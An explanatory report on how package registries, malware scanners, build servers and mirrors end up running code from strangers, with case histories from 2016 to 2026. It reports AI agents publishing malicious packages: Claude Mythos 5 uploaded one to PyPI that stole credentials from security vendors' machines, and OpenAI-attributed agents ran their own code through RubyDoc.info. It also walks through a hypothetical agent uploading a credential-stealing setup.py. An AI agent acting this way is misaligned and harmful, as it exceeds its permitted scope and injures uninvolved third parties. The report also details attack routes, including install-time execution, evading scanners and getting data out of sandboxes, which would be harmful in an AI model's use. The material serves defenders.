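# How automated defences spread harmful software made by AI agents

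## How registries, scanners and build systems run code from strangers

Programmers rarely write every part of a program themselves. They build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, and they get most of them from a package registry, a public service where anyone can publish packages for others to install. PyPI serves Python, npm serves JavaScript and RubyGems serves Ruby. Some packages are malicious, so companies and registries have built defensive automation, meaning systems that act on their own to protect software users. Malware scanners examine packages for malicious code, vulnerability scanners check a project for known security flaws, and automatic takedowns block packages that look dangerous.

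Some automated systems run the packages they receive, so a harmful package can run on machines its maker never targeted. The maker can be an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands and using websites on its own. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package to PyPI during a security test. The package ran on 15 outside machines, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security vendors checking new packages.

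### Publishing and change feeds

Publishing to a registry requires a free account. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has also required publishers to use a second login factor, which makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't vet the people who open them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in spring 2026, users create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, in addition to releasing new versions of existing ones. PyPI relies on outside security researchers who scan the uploads and report malware through a priority channel. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, complains that systems further down the line still treat a package's presence on a registry as a reason to trust it. His company, StepSecurity, sells protection against such packages, but the observation fits how installers work, since they fetch whatever the registry offers under the requested name.

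Researchers can scan new uploads quickly because registries announce them. PyPI's *RSS Feeds* describes three kinds of public, machine-readable feed, which list new projects, new releases across the whole registry, and new releases of a single project. PyPI also keeps a more detailed journal that gives every upload and removal a serial number. A program fetches the latest number, waits, and then requests everything that has happened since. The sample program in PyPI's documentation checks every five seconds. In its sample output, a new release and its file have the same timestamp, to the second.

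PyPI plans to retire the interface behind the journal, and PyPI's *API reference* directs new users to the RSS feeds. Existing tools still use both. One open-source monitoring program has a mode, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, that follows the journal for every package on PyPI, partly to catch files that a publisher adds some time after the original release.

Mirrors also follow these announcements. A mirror is a copy of all or part of a registry on someone else's server, and PyPI encourages organisations that download a lot to keep one. A mirror that only copies files doesn't run them, so a malicious package can stay on it indefinitely without harming it, but anyone who installs the package from the mirror gets the malicious code.

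### Downloading, installing and importing

Downloading a package copies a file to a machine. Installing it puts its contents where the programming language can find them, which sometimes requires building the package first. Importing it loads the code into a running program. In all three languages, a stranger's code can run as soon as someone installs the package, which is called install-time execution. Most people would expect the code to start running only at the import.

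Whether installing a Python package runs its author's code depends largely on the file format. A source distribution contains the raw source code, while a wheel is a ready-built archive. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, the standard installer, pip, uses the source distribution when it cannot find a wheel, and builds a wheel from it. For older projects, pip does this by running a file named setup.py, according to its documentation. That file is an ordinary Python program by the package's author, and it runs with the permissions of whoever typed the install command, so it can read that person's private keys as well as compile code.

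Newer projects use a standard build interface that works in a separate environment. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* warns that the build program can still read the user's files, so this separation is not a sandbox. The older method is also still common. The handbook cites a count from the PyTexas 2026 conference that found 454 of the top 1,000 PyPI packages still shipped a setup.py.

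Installing a wheel only unpacks files, but a wheel can depend on other packages. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* points out that if even one of those is a source distribution, code can run during installation. Downloading a package with pip can also run code. *Python packaging* warns readers never to use `pip download` on an untrusted source distribution, because pip will try to build it. Fetching the file directly from PyPI avoids this.

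A wheel's contents can still be unsafe, because the code can run soon after installation. Importing a package runs its opening file. A package can also install a .pth startup file, and Python executes certain lines in such files every time it starts, whether or not anyone imports the package. A malicious release of litellm, a popular Python package, used this method in March 2026. PyPI's report describes the malware as running on install, but according to the handbook, the malware in version 1.82.8 ran the next time Python started. An automated machine typically starts Python moments after installing something, so the difference there may be a few seconds. Python's developers have agreed to stop .pth files from running code, but only from version 3.18 onward.

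JavaScript package installers have recently become stricter. Until July 2026, npm's installer ran lifecycle scripts from every package it installed, including the dependencies of dependencies. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) argued that very few packages need this privilege, mostly those that compile parts written in C or C++. Version 12 of the installer turned the scripts off unless the user allows them, as GitHub, which runs npm, announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Two rival installers, pnpm and Bun, had already done the same.

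npm used to start a build when a package included a build file named binding.gyp, even if the package had no script. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists this implicit build among the things that now need permission under the new default. However, users of older versions keep the old behaviour unless they change their settings, and a package's code still runs when someone imports it.

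Ruby packages, or gems, run code during installation if they contain an extension, usually a part written in C that Ruby needs to compile. According to *Hacking extconf.rb*, the installer runs a Ruby file from the gem, by convention extconf.rb, which writes build instructions that the installer then carries out. The official RubyGems guide presents building on the user's machine as the normal way to ship an extension. Since extconf.rb is a full Ruby program, its author can put any code in it. For this reason, a user asked RubyGems to flag gems with extensions in *Indicate whether a gem will build extensions* on GitHub, and a maintainer turned the request into an open discussion.

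### How malware scanners work

A malware scanner can read a package's code or run it, and many vendors do both. To read the code, the scanner unpacks the archive and searches for suspicious features, such as a long stretch of scrambled text or an install script that opens a network connection. Reading is safer because none of the package's code runs, provided that the scanner obtains the file without triggering a build.

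Attackers know what these scanners look for. OSV's *MAL-2026-6415*, a July 2026 record in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, describes a JavaScript package that lured developers looking for tools to work with Claude. The package split every telltale term, including the name of the function that starts other programs, into fragments that were joined only when the code ran, so a search for the whole term would find nothing. Socket, a company that scans packages, reports that several waves of malware used the binding.gyp route and got past scanners that checked only the declared install scripts.

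The alternative is detonation, which means running a suspect package in a test machine to watch what it does. Sharma says StepSecurity's own system creates a fresh, short-lived machine for each package, runs the package there, and records every network address it contacts, every process it starts and every file it touches. Scrambled code has to unscramble itself to work, so scrambling that stops a reader from understanding the code does little to hide its behaviour in this test.

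Detonation is useful only if the hostile code executes. A program that steals passwords, for example, reveals their destination when it tries to send them. A scanner must do more than install a package, because a harmful wheel may do nothing until Python restarts or a program imports the package. The test machine also has to behave like a victim's machine, so the code can steal anything the operator has left within its reach.

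### Build servers and their credentials

Many software projects use continuous integration (CI), in which servers build and test a project automatically whenever its code changes. A typical run starts on a clean machine, fetches the project's code, installs the packages the project depends on and runs the tests. An active project may do this dozens of times a day with nobody watching, and every installed package can execute code during each run.

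CI servers often hold valuable credentials because they do more than test code. A server that releases new versions automatically needs a key to publish in the project's name, and one that updates a live website needs access to the company's cloud account. Many operators give the server standing credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that stay on the machine permanently, and any code that runs there may be able to read them.

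Long-lived publishing tokens are risky, according to PyPI's report, because a thief can use one long after a theft that nobody noticed. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, in which the build service obtains a short-lived token for each release, so a thief would have to use a stolen one almost at once. GitHub also expects to stop npm tokens that skip the second login factor from publishing directly, starting around January 2027. These tokens will still be able to prepare a release, but a person will have to approve it.

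Developers can also limit which new code enters a build. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of every dependency, so a new release stays out until someone updates the file. Many installations do not use one. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of litellm installs fetched the newest version. It appears to have compared about 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, over roughly two and a half hours, with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute. The estimate covers one package and does not separate CI servers from other machines, but it suggests that a malicious release of a popular package can spread widely before anyone has looked at it.

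### Dependency confusion

An unknown package has no steady stream of users. One way to get some is dependency confusion, which means publishing a package under a name that someone's instructions or internal systems already request. For example, if a company's server looks on PyPI for an internal package that the company never published, and a stranger has registered that name there, the server may install the stranger's code. An outdated setup guide creates the same risk if it names a package that nobody ever published. Claude Mythos 5 took its package name from a guide like this.

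Typosquatting, where the attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular name, depends on someone mistyping that name. In dependency confusion, the publisher does not have to persuade anyone, because requests for the package's name already exist and may recur on a schedule. But the publisher cannot control who else installs the package, since every scanner and mirror that watches the public registry's feeds can see it.

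### The first hour of an invented upload

Harrow Freight is an imaginary haulage company. Its setup guide includes an instruction for its build servers to install a Python package named harrow-routes, which the company never published. An AI agent finds the guide, opens a PyPI account and uploads a source distribution under that name. The package's setup.py collects any passwords it can find and sends them to an outside address. The times below are illustrative.

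| Time after upload | System | What it does with the package |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | PyPI | **Copies**: stores the file and announces it in the feeds |
| Under 1 minute | Feed monitor | **Reads** only the name, version and description |
| 1 minute | Mirror | **Copies** the file |
| 2 minutes | Malware scanner that reads code | **Reads** the unpacked files |
| 4 minutes | Malware scanner that detonates packages | **Runs** setup.py by installing the package |
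| 20 minutes | Harrow Freight's CI server | **Runs** setup.py by following the setup guide |
| 22 minutes | Vulnerability scanner on the same CI server | **Reads** the list of installed packages and finds no known flaw |
| 55 minutes | PyPI's quarantine system | Blocks further installs |

The vulnerability scanner misses the package because it checks the project against a database of reported flaws, and nobody has reported this one yet. PyPI can quarantine a suspect package, which reversibly blocks its installation, without a staff member stepping in. Reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight, and enough of them trigger the block. Quarantine after 55 minutes would be quick compared with the two attacks that PyPI's report covers, where it came 2 hours 32 minutes and 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. It would still be too late for Harrow Freight, whose passwords were stolen at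 minute 20, and the mirror might keep offering its copy until it synced with the registry.

Several vendors watch the same feeds, so the detonation at minute 4 would probably happen in several places at about the same time. The agent was targeting one company's server, but it would first receive data from a number of security firms.

### Reach and blast radius

Reach, one measure of the damage, is the number of separate machines that run a harmful package. If six vendors each run harrow-routes on one machine to analyse it and one CI server installs it, its reach is seven. The mirror, the feed monitor and the scanner that only reads code don't add to its reach because they don't run the package, but some of them add to the download count. Repeated downloads by one machine can also raise that count, so download figures are a poor guide to reach.

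A harmful package's blast radius is the machines that run it and whatever their stolen credentials open. A package with a reach of seven can therefore do more harm than one with a reach of several hundred. Six test machines that hold no credentials add little to the blast radius, but Harrow Freight's single CI server could add a great deal if it holds a key for publishing a package that thousands of other companies install. A thief could use that key to send malicious code to all of them.

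### Three roles that automation can play

A malware sample can steal credentials from the scanner that examines it. This happened to one of the vendors that installed Claude Mythos 5's package. Its scanner was doing its ordinary job when, during the installation, the hostile code took credentials from the machine.

A trusted security tool can also spread harmful software if someone tampers with the tool itself. Trivy is a vulnerability scanner that many projects run inside their build systems, often where it can access publishing keys. PyPI traces the malicious releases of litellm and of a second package, telnyx, to a token that leaked through an exploited Trivy dependency. Isolating unknown packages would not have helped these projects, because they had chosen to run Trivy and trusted it.

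Convenience services run strangers' code as a side effect of their main task. RubyDoc.info generates documentation on the fly for published gems (Open Hub, *RubyDoc.info*). In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) found that AI agents, which they attribute to OpenAI, had used the site to run their own code. Kitts and colleagues worked from the uploaded gems and could not see the agents' reasoning. Willison (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes a comment in which one gem's author described the gem as a "malicious crawler" working through a RubyDoc.info machine, so the author evidently used the service deliberately.

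Malware scanners and tools like Trivy are part of defensive automation, while documentation builders are not, because they don't protect anyone. Any of these systems may run a harmful package, but the distinction matters to their operators. A company that runs malware to analyse it expects attacks every day and can prepare its machines, whereas the people who run a documentation site may not think of themselves as handling malware at all.

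## 2016 to 2024: early measurements of who runs an unknown package

In late 2015, Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, began uploading packages with misspelled names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems to find out how many machines would run them. The experiment was for his bachelor's thesis, published in 2016. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, he used 214 names. An algorithm generated 166 of them from the possible typos of two package names, and he chose the rest by guessing how people misspell things.

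Each package ran a small notification program during installation. The program collected basic facts about the machine, including whether the installation had administrator rights, and sent them to a web server at the university. It also warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package and linked to a page about the research. Tschacher didn't ask the machines' owners for permission. He argued that he could prove the danger only by running code on real systems.

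Between early November 2015 and late January 2016, the program ran 45,334 times on 17,289 hosts. Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, describes the hosts as unique internet addresses. These approximate the number of machines, because an office can share one address and a laptop can use several. PyPI accounted for 15,221 addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. These counts add up to slightly more than 17,289, perhaps because some addresses installed packages from more than one registry.

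Help Net Security reports that about half of the confirmed installations had administrator rights, while Edge reports that 43 percent of installers did. The figures may differ because one counts installations and the other counts the people or machines behind them. By either figure, a malicious version of the same packages could have taken full control of several thousand machines.

Tschacher also used the first machines to find more names. On Linux and similar systems, the notification program searched users' command history for other packages requested by the wrong name. He registered some of these names for the second phase of the experiment, and Edge reports that they worked well. PyPI's operators, who knew about the research while it was under way, asked him to remove part of the history search.

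The data are less informative about who started each installation. Some requests came from American government and military networks, and many came from universities. Roughly 10 percent of the addresses that Tschacher could match to a host name belonged to Amazon's cloud service, where a server might be a programmer's rented machine, a build server or a malware scanner. Very few people visited the page about the research. Help Net Security concludes that most users never noticed the warning, but it could also be that nobody was watching some of the installations.

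### Later tests with misspelled names

In July 2018, William Bengtson, another researcher, registered about 1,100 names on PyPI, which he formed by deleting the hyphens and underscores from the names of popular packages. Anyone who installed one got an error message with the correct name. *Further analysis of PyPI typosquatting* (Edge, 2020) reports 530,950 installation commands in a little over two years, not counting mirrors and companies' private copies. Bengtson estimated that malicious packages could have compromised 530,950 machines, but this assumes that every command came from a different machine. In Tschacher's experiment, each address ran the code 2.6 times on average. At that ratio, the 530,950 commands would have come from about 200,000 machines.

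Partridge, in *typosquatting nltk on pypi*, found almost the same ratio in a smaller test. The package took the name ntlk, a misspelling of the popular language-processing package nltk, and sent a short message to Partridge's server whenever someone installed it. In about seven months it recorded 28,839 installations from 10,938 addresses. Partridge then sorted the installations by the type of network they came from:

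| Network | Share of installations |
|---|---|
| Home and other internet providers | 76.1% |
| Cloud and hosting companies | 17.9% |
| Universities | 4.0% |
| Unidentified | 1.6% |
| Company networks | 0.2% |
| Government | 0.1% |

Partridge thinks most of the cloud installations came from people working on remote servers, though some may have come from security scanners that test PyPI packages. Even if all the cloud installations came from scanners, scanners would account for less than a fifth of the total, unless many also connect through home internet providers.

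So many people mistype popular package names that a few dozen scanners would hardly change the totals in these experiments. If nobody types a package's name, those scanners could account for most or all of its runs.

### Birsan's test of company build systems

Alex Birsan, a security researcher, tested dependency confusion instead of misspellings. In 2020 he noticed that some PayPal code visible on GitHub and elsewhere listed the packages it used, some of which existed only inside the company. He registered the names of those private packages on npm, and later did the same for other companies and on PyPI and RubyGems. He also found private names on package hosting services, in internet forums and in the JavaScript files of public websites, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*.

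By the time Birsan published his results in February 2021, his code had run inside more than 35 companies. The Hacker News (2021) lists Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp, Tesla and Uber among them. Every company had allowed security testing, through either a public programme that pays for reported flaws or a private agreement. Birsan earned more than $130,000 in rewards.

Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* explains how Birsan knew that the code had run. Each package looked up an internet address through a server he controlled, and hid the machine's user name, current folder and IP address in the request. Corporate firewalls often allow such lookups even when they block other traffic. Birsan then matched the IP address to a company. According to Node Weekly, the user name and home folder provided further evidence in PayPal's case, and he verified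 that the package had entered the corporate network before reporting it.

More than 75 percent of the calls Birsan logged came from companies using npm packages. This partly reflects where he had found package names. He identified internal Ruby packages at only eight organisations, and four of them, including Shopify, were vulnerable. The Stack's *Security researcher hacks Apple, Google, Microsoft, after compromising upstream software packages* quotes him as saying that Shopify's build system installed his package "only a few hours" after he uploaded it.

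Malware scanners were also examining these packages. Sonatype, which sells one, began flagging them in mid-2020 and contacted Birsan, who said they were part of a research project. The packages kept reaching companies after that, because Sonatype's warnings protected only its own customers. Birsan published more than 200 packages in 100 to 1,000 versions each, so anyone watching the registries would have seen at least 20,000 releases. Any scanner that ran these releases with internet access could have added calls to his log.

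Sonatype's account doesn't describe a separate test for removing calls from scanners. Matching addresses to companies would have excluded most of them, because a call from a security vendor's network doesn't point to PayPal or Shopify. It would not have excluded a scanner that a target company ran on its own network, although the user name and folder might have revealed one. Birsan was counting vulnerable companies, so he had little reason to count scanners. His results therefore give a good idea of how many companies a package can enter, but not of how many machines ran his code in total.

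### What download counts include

Public download counts are much easier to get than reports from running code, but they combine downloads by people and by machines. In 2014, npm's *numeric precision matters* explained that the registry counted every successful download of a package file, including those by build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package for analysis. Mirrors alone copied a new package to dozens of servers worldwide as soon as it appeared. npm didn't estimate what share of downloads was automatic, but it said filtering out robots was hard and never fully accurate, and advised people to treat the numbers as a rough guide to popularity.

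Some automated systems add more to the download count than others. A mirror normally downloads each version once. A build server often reuses a saved copy, but one that starts every run on a clean machine may download the package each time. A single project with a busy build system can therefore add more downloads than all the mirrors together. Counts can also be too low because, as Partridge points out, people can install a package from a mirror without PyPI's statistics recording it.

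An unknown package can get downloads almost immediately. In a January 2022 Stack Overflow question, *So 2 days ago I published my first npm package*, a programmer asked why the package had 111 downloads when nobody had heard of it and its description was blank. Another user replied that robots were probably downloading random packages, which fits npm's explanation, though this is a single anecdote.

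Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and several people have warned that attackers could register the invented names. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a 2024 experiment in which Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security uploaded an empty package under one such name, huggingface-cli. To try to exclude automated downloads from his count, he also uploaded a dummy package called blabladsa123. Nobody had a reason to install the dummy, so its downloads would show roughly how many of huggingface-cli's downloads came from scanners and mirrors.

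Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 731* gives more than 15,000, without explaining the difference. Lanyado also found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their public code, including the installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba, so some of the demand was real.

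The dummy is a sensible control, but Lanyado didn't publish its download count, so readers can't check the subtraction or learn how many automated downloads an unwanted package receives. The control may also undercount automated downloads, since scanners might download a package more often if its name resembles a well-known AI company's than if its name is random letters. Because huggingface-cli was empty, it could not report whether anyone had installed it.

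npm and Lanyado both treated scanner traffic as noise that made it harder to see how many people used a package. This made sense for their purposes, but scanners that execute a package are part of its reach. A message from running code, like those that Tschacher and Partridge collected, is better evidence of reach, although it can miss machines that block outgoing connections.

### Antivirus sandboxes with internet access

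*The Adventures of AV and the Leaky Sandbox* (Klein and Kotler, 2017), a paper for the Black Hat security conference, showed that attackers can use antivirus software to steal data from company computers that are blocked from the internet or can reach only a few approved services. Antivirus software on those computers may still send suspicious files to its maker, which often runs them in a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing software. Malware inside the company can hide stolen data in a file that the antivirus software will forward. If the sandbox can reach the internet, the file can send the data to the attacker when it runs there.

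Klein and Kotler tested ten antivirus products in February and March 2017 and got data out through four of them, made by Avira, ESET, Kaspersky and Comodo. They used only simple methods, so they cautioned that the other six products were not necessarily safe. They also got data out through three online services that analyse suspicious files, including Google's VirusTotal.

The paper also helps explain why scanners are hard to count. Klein and Kotler encountered 44 sandbox machines, which they grouped into 22 types by their technical features. Files from three of the vendors ran on the same type of machine, which suggests that vendors were sharing samples or using the same outside service. Files first ran minutes to hours after submission, but some ran again days or weeks later. One submission could therefore lead to runs at several companies over a long period.

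Many of the sandboxes connected through consumer internet providers, so an installation from a home connection may not come from a person. This applies to Partridge's figures too, but it probably doesn't overturn the result, since thousands of home addresses installed a package whose name was an easy spelling mistake to make. For a package with only a few dozen installations, however, the network address alone would be poor evidence of who ran it.

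Klein and Kotler reported the problem to the companies, which disagreed about whether to change anything:

| Company or service | Response in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Avira | Fixed it in ten and a half hours |
| ESET | Fixed it by mid-May |
| Comodo | Fixed it in late May |
| Kaspersky | Told concerned customers how to stop sending files to the sandbox |
| VirusTotal | Declined to change it |
| Joe Security | Fixed it in three and a half days |
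| Payload Security | Declined to comment |

VirusTotal said that it deliberately connected its sandboxes to the internet to record the traffic between malware and the servers controlling it. Some malicious programs do little until they download a second program, so a sandbox without internet access may never record the harmful part.

Klein and Kotler proposed a compromise in which sandboxes would block internet access for files from inside a customer's network and allow it for files from the internet. They reasoned that a file downloaded from a public website can't contain a company's secrets, so it has nothing useful to send out.

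That reasoning applies to data already inside the file, but not to data on the machine that runs it. The paper describes a sandbox as "not a sensitive environment", where malware can run without harming real users or resources. Under the proposed rule, a package from a public registry would keep its internet access because it came from outside, so it could send its publisher any password or key left on the test machine.

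## 2025 to spring 2026: malware spreads through build systems and a vulnerability scanner

Birsan's packages, like Tschacher's and Partridge's, did little more than report that they had run. In 2025 and 2026, attackers used similar routes to steal credentials from build servers, then used those credentials to publish more malware. People appear to have started most of these attacks, but automated systems spread much of the malware.

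### A compromised GitHub action, March 2025

GitHub Actions is GitHub's CI service. Developers assemble builds partly from ready-made steps called actions, which anyone can publish. One of them, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change affects. An attacker took it over in March 2025, when more than 23,000 repositories (project folders on GitHub) used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

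The attacker reached tj-actions/changed-files through two other projects that help programmers find mistakes in code. In December 2024, the attacker submitted a change to a repository belonging to SpotBugs. The project's CI automatically ran the submitted code, which stole a maintainer's GitHub token. Three months later, the attacker used this token to reach the secrets of a second SpotBugs repository, including a token from someone who also maintained reviewdog, a collection of code-checking actions. On 11 March 2025, the attacker used that second token to replace a reviewdog action with a malicious version for just under two hours. The CI system of tj-actions used this action, so it ran the malicious version and leaked a token with permission to change tj-actions/changed-files.

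Automation also helped the attacker plant the malicious code. The attacker disguised the change as the work of Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates, and it ended up in a proposal from the real bot. The project merged such proposals automatically, so nobody had to approve the change.

The first target was agentkit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets AI agents carry out transactions. Coinbase had started using tj-actions/changed-files in agentkit a week before the attack. At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, agentkit's CI ran a version of the action made for it and leaked a token with permission to change agentkit's code. A maintainer removed the affected build step at 16:37 after a security report, and Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack had done no damage.

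Twenty minutes later, the attacker targeted the other projects that used the action. Most projects referred to the action by a version tag, such as v39, a label that the action's owner can move to different code. The attacker moved every tag to the malicious code, so any project that used a tag would run that code in its next build, even if the project itself had not changed. The code printed the build's secrets in the build log, which anyone can read if the project is public. Unit 42 could not explain why an attacker who had worked quietly for months would switch to such a conspicuous method.

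The number of projects at risk was much larger than the number that leaked anything. Unit 42 mapped the projects that depended on the reviewdog action, directly or through other actions, and found nearly 160,000 at the outermost level of its map alone. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that Endor Labs, another security company, found 5,416 repositories that referred to tj-actions/changed-files. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack and 218, or about 4 percent of the 5,416, leaked secrets.

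GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, reached a similar result by a different method. It found 1,104 builds that had run during the attack, 276 of which showed signs of the malicious code. Those 276 builds exposed 603 secrets, but 77 percent were temporary GitHub tokens that expire when the build ends. The owners of 256 other builds had already deleted their logs as a precaution, so the true count may be higher.

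Most projects escaped because they didn't run a build in those hours. Others had pinned the action by referring to one exact version of its code with an identifier that can't be reassigned. About 30 percent of the references GitGuardian found were pinned.

### The Shai-Hulud worm, September 2025

A worm, which is malware that copies itself to new victims, spread through npm in September 2025. It became known as Shai-Hulud and began with a package called @ctrl/tinycolor, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025).

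The worm's cycle started when a person or a build server installed an infected package and its install script ran. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes the later steps. The script searched the machine for credentials, especially GitHub tokens and cloud service keys. It sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. Then it logged in to npm as the developer whose credentials it had found, added itself to that developer's other packages and published them as new versions. Installing any of those versions could start the cycle again.

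Unlike Birsan's packages, the infected ones already had users, so each stolen publishing token gave the worm the audience of everything its owner maintained.

On 23 September, the Singaporean agency reported more than 180 infected packages and CISA reported more than 500. The lower figure may come from an earlier tally. Some of the packages belonged to CrowdStrike, a large security company, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

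Automation also helped to stop the worm. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September, removed more than 500 infected packages and made npm reject uploads that contained known traces of the malware. The worm could spread only by publishing packages, so blocking these uploads stopped it from spreading. However, such a filter recognises only code that someone has already studied, and a rewritten worm appeared ten weeks later.

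### The second worm, November 2025

The new version reached npm on 24 November 2025. It ran before a package was installed instead of after, so it could run even if the installation then failed. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) combined the lists of seven security vendors and counted 1,092 infected versions of 796 packages. Together, the packages normally had more than 20 million downloads a week.

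The worm could infect up to 100 packages per victim without instructions from the attacker. If it found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it searched GitHub for a token stolen from an earlier victim and posted the new victim's data under the earlier victim's account. If this also failed and it had no npm credentials to spread with, it tried to delete the user's files. According to Unit 42, it ran mostly in the background on developers' machines, so the installation seemed to finish normally.

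Like the attack on tj-actions, this one began with a convenience feature in CI, an automated job at the software company PostHog that assigned reviewers to proposed changes. The security company Aikido found that for 74 days, any outsider could make this job run their code by proposing a change.

Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, published an unusually clear account of how the worm passed through a company. Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, gives the times in US Pacific time:

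| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:03 | The worm infects packages from another project, AsyncAPI, that some Postman services use |
| 21:00 | An automated Postman build installs the infected packages |
| Next 15 minutes | The worm publishes three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages |
| 24 November, 00:04 | Postman staff report unusual publishing activity |
| 00:31 | Postman revokes the stolen token |
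| 02:11 | Postman finishes identifying the 17 packages and acts on them |
| 07:56 | npm's staff remove the last infected versions |

The project had no proper lock file, so the build fetched the newest AsyncAPI release. The build also had access to a token that could publish many of Postman's packages, and 17 of them lacked a setting that would have rejected it. After AsyncAPI's packages were infected, no one had to make a decision for 51 infected versions to be released under Postman's name. The staff noticed only about three hours later.

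Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours, but his timeline shows that some infected versions were available for almost 11 hours after the build. Postman could withdraw only 13 of the 17 packages itself. Other public packages depended on the remaining four, and npm doesn't let publishers withdraw such packages because this could break other people's software. Postman marked these four as deprecated and had to ask npm to remove them, which delayed their removal.

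### Which machines the second worm infected

The worm posted the data it stole publicly, so researchers could study its victims in more detail than usual. For *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), the cloud security company Wiz collected more than 30,000 repositories that the worm had created. About 24,000 contained a file describing the infected machine, and roughly half of these files were distinct. Wiz used the files to guess what kind of machine each came from.

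Only 23 percent of the infections were on developers' machines. Most of the rest appear to have been on CI servers, typically running Linux inside containers, which are lightweight isolated environments. GitHub's CI service was by far the most common. In 99 percent of cases the worm started during installation, before anyone could have used the package.

The pattern was almost the reverse of Partridge's result for a misspelled package name, which mostly reached home connections. The methods differ, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that people make typing mistakes, while a build server requests the correct name every time. The server will therefore rarely install a misspelled package, but it will fetch a bad release of a real one within hours.

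Neither the 30,000 repositories nor the roughly 12,000 distinct files is a reliable count of machines. A build that ran several times could post the same data repeatedly, and Wiz calls its method of identifying machines basic. Some of the Linux containers could also have belonged to malware scanners running the packages to see what they did, because a scanner's test machine would look much like a build server in these files. Wiz doesn't estimate how many did.

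Two packages, @postman/tunnel-agent and then one from AsyncAPI, accounted for the most infections, together more than 60 percent. The worm reached Postman's publishing token through one unattended build. Without that token, it would probably have infected far fewer machines.

An automated service that converts JavaScript packages for Java users also carried the worm outside npm when its routine mirroring copied an infected PostHog release to Maven Central, the main Java registry. Wiz saw no active spread there. The attackers also used a stolen key to publish a harmful AsyncAPI extension for code editors on another registry, Open VSX.

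The registry withdrew the extension on 26 November, which stopped new installations, but editors that had already installed it kept running it. The official version had gone back from 1.0.1 to 1.0.0, so editors with the malicious 1.0.1 found nothing newer to install. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* attributes more than 90 percent of the late infections to this one extension and says that Wiz reported the problem to AsyncAPI on 23 December.

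Malware on a single developer's computer could also do serious damage. Staff at Trigger.dev, which makes tools for background jobs, realised something was wrong on 25 November, when an intruder began overwriting code in many of the company's repositories under one engineer's name.

The stolen data contained up to 400,000 unique strings that looked like secrets, but Wiz could confirm only about 2.5 percent of them. More than half of those were short-lived tokens. The npm tokens were more worrying because over 60 percent still worked about a week after the attack. Anyone who had copied them from the public repositories could have used them to publish more malware.

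### Trivy, March 2026

Aqua Security makes the open-source vulnerability scanner Trivy, which projects often run in CI through two actions, trivy-action and setup-trivy. More than 10,000 CI workflows used these actions, according to Phoenix Security.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's CI and stole a powerful token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the company missed some. The attackers kept their access and returned less than three weeks later.

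Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the original mistake to a CI trigger that lets code from proposed changes run with the project's privileges. Attackers had entered SpotBugs and PostHog the same way. GitHub made this risky setup harder to create by accident in June 2026, after at least three large attacks had started with it.

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all seven of setup-trivy's to malicious code. They also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. As with tj-actions, projects that referred to the actions by tag started running the malicious code without changing anything themselves.

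The malicious actions collected credentials before running the real scan. They encrypted passwords, cloud keys, publishing tokens and anything else of value that the build could reach, and sent them to the attackers. The scan then produced its usual report, so a developer checking the results would have seen nothing strange.

Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 that evening, but it also lists trivy-action as exposed until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers used access that Aqua had not yet closed off to publish two more malicious Trivy releases, this time as container images.

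Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected, even though they include a version of Trivy. The company copies changes from the open-source project into its commercial version only after a delay and a security review, so the malicious release never reached it. The delay had the effect of a cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore very new versions.

### From Trivy to litellm and telnyx

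Five days after the tampering, the attack reached PyPI. The litellm package gives programs a single way to use language models from many companies, so the machines that run it often hold keys for several AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project believes the break-in began with Trivy, which it used in CI to scan its code. PyPI traces the telnyx releases to Trivy too.

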